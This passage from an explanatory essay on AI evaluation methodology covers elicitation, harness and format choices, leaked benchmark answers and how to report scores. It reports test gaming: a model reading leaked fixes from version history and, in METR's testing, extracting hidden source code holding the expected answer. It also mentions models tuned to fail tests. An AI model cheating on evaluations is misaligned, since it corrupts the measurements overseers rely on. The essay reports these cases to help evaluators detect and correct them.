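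METR's checks make this result more convincing. The researcher read transcripts of tasks where the new harnesses did much worse and found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained line breaks or spaces. After correcting those scores, the researcher raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which hardly changed the result. A low score that remains after such checks is much better evidence of a limit than a low score from a first run.

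### Scores that overstate capability

Elicitation can also make a score too high. An evaluator who tries many prompts on the test and reports the best one will get a score that is partly luck, as the EmotionPrompt results showed. METR's remedy is to improve the prompt and harness on a development set, then score the model on separate tasks. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the evaluator has probably fitted the prompt too closely to the development tasks.

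A prompt can also improve results on one kind of task and worsen them on another. The prompt that led GPT-5.4 mini to leave fixed code unchanged 88.5% of the time also made it more likely to leave broken code unchanged. On 150 tasks where an earlier patch had not fixed the bug, it wrongly made no change 93.6% of the time with that prompt, compared with 77.3% with the plain bug report. Gloaguen and colleagues could have reported a large gain if they had tested only fixed code.

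Leaked answers can make higher effort look more useful than it is. SWE-Bench Pro originally gave agents each project's version history, which can include the real fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest settings (p = 0.008). Part of the apparent gain in ability at high effort may therefore come from searching more for the leaked answer.

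Cheating can leave an evaluator with no usable score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
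|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first is the most cautious, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it hadn't been able to cheat. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval became very wide.

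### Default behavior or best performance

Evaluators disagree about whether to report a model's default performance or its best. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* argues for reporting what users receive. The evaluation company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Users who switch on the fallback to Opus get performance close to the higher score. Neither score measures how well Fable could answer all the questions itself.

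Reporting default behavior has other advantages. Other people can repeat the test, and the score doesn't depend on the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. The score also reflects ordinary costs. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks every effort level solved, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Few companies would pay that for routine work. But defaults change, so a score measured with Claude Code's default effort in February 2026 would not have described what most users got in late March.

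METR argues for measuring a model's best achievable performance when the purpose is to assess danger. Once a developer releases a model, many people will try to get more from it, and someone who steals the weights can train it further. Active elicitation also makes it harder to hide if a developer has tuned a model to fail a particular test. But elicitation has no natural stopping point. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, so a result can depend heavily on how much work the evaluator put in.

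In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators to grade every model's output in the same way but lets them choose prompts and settings to suit their goal. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt suits a model should keep the prompt fixed, while one who wants to know what the model can do should look for a prompt that works well with it.

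The choice of edit format can change which model looks better. On Aider's refactoring tasks, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 narrowly beat GPT-4 Turbo with search/replace blocks and narrowly lost to it with unified diffs. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but a report that used only one format would have shown one model ahead.

A company choosing a coding tool mostly needs results at the settings and prices it will use. A government judging whether a model could help an attacker needs the best result the model can achieve, because the attacker can work on prompts for weeks. Someone who suspects a decline, as BridgeMind did, needs results from the same tasks and settings on both dates. Publishing both the default and the best score would serve all these readers, provided the report states how the evaluator obtained each.

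### A procedure for reporting a result

An evaluator can guard against most of these errors with six steps.

1. State the configuration. This includes the model version, system prompt, output format, harness, tools, effort setting, temperature, token limit and date, and how the score treats refusals and answers from another model.
2. Vary the output format and the effort setting. Two formats and the lowest, default and highest effort levels are a reasonable minimum.
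3. Repeat each task several times in each configuration, and explain how the score combines the attempts.
4. Inspect the failures for omitted work. Sorting them into unfinished, refused, cut off and wrong gives the share of tasks fully attempted. A script such as Gauthier's node count is safer than a language model for this, because language models that grade clinical notes tend to overlook omissions, the problem that gives *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* its title.
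5. Choose prompts on separate tasks that don't count towards the reported score, and check the test for leaked answers and cheating.
6. Report a range from the default score to the best score, with the random error of each. For GPT-4 Turbo on Aider's tasks, this would have been 20% to 61%.

METR and AISI recommend much of this already, though with different emphases.

| Step | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
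| State the configuration | Publish a report on the results, with any warning signs | Use shared formats and documentation, and take the token budget into account |
| Vary format and effort | Run several versions of the model and harness, or justify a choice, and use the best | Measure scores across token budgets, and try all promising prompt techniques |
| Repeat | Treat widely varying results on one task as a warning sign | Report reliability at each budget |
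| Inspect failures | Read every test run that fell short and describe why | Detect and fix egregious failures |
| Use separate tasks | Improve the harness on a development set | Keep test data from leaking |
| Report a range | Give one score for full capability, plus a safety margin | Give a curve |

The AISI column combines AISI's work on token budgets with its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which also recommends that researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report techniques that didn't work. The Network's guidance adds that evaluators should document each prompt change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Readers can then see how much of a gain came from trying many versions of the prompt.

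METR goes further than the procedure above in dealing with laziness. When a spurious failure appears in the final test, METR lets the evaluator fix the cause and rerun the task, repair the failure and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. METR acknowledges that this can overestimate capability if an evaluator wrongly treats a failure as spurious. For unfinished work, rerunning the task is safer, because counting the run as a success assumes that the model would have got the missing part right.

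The main obstacle is cost. Running Aider's 89 tasks three times for each combination of two formats and three effort levels would take 1,602 task attempts instead of 89. An evaluator who can run the benchmark only twice should usually change the configuration for the second run. For GPT-4 Turbo, repeating the first run would have reduced a standard error of about 4 points, while one run with unified diffs revealed a difference of 41 points.
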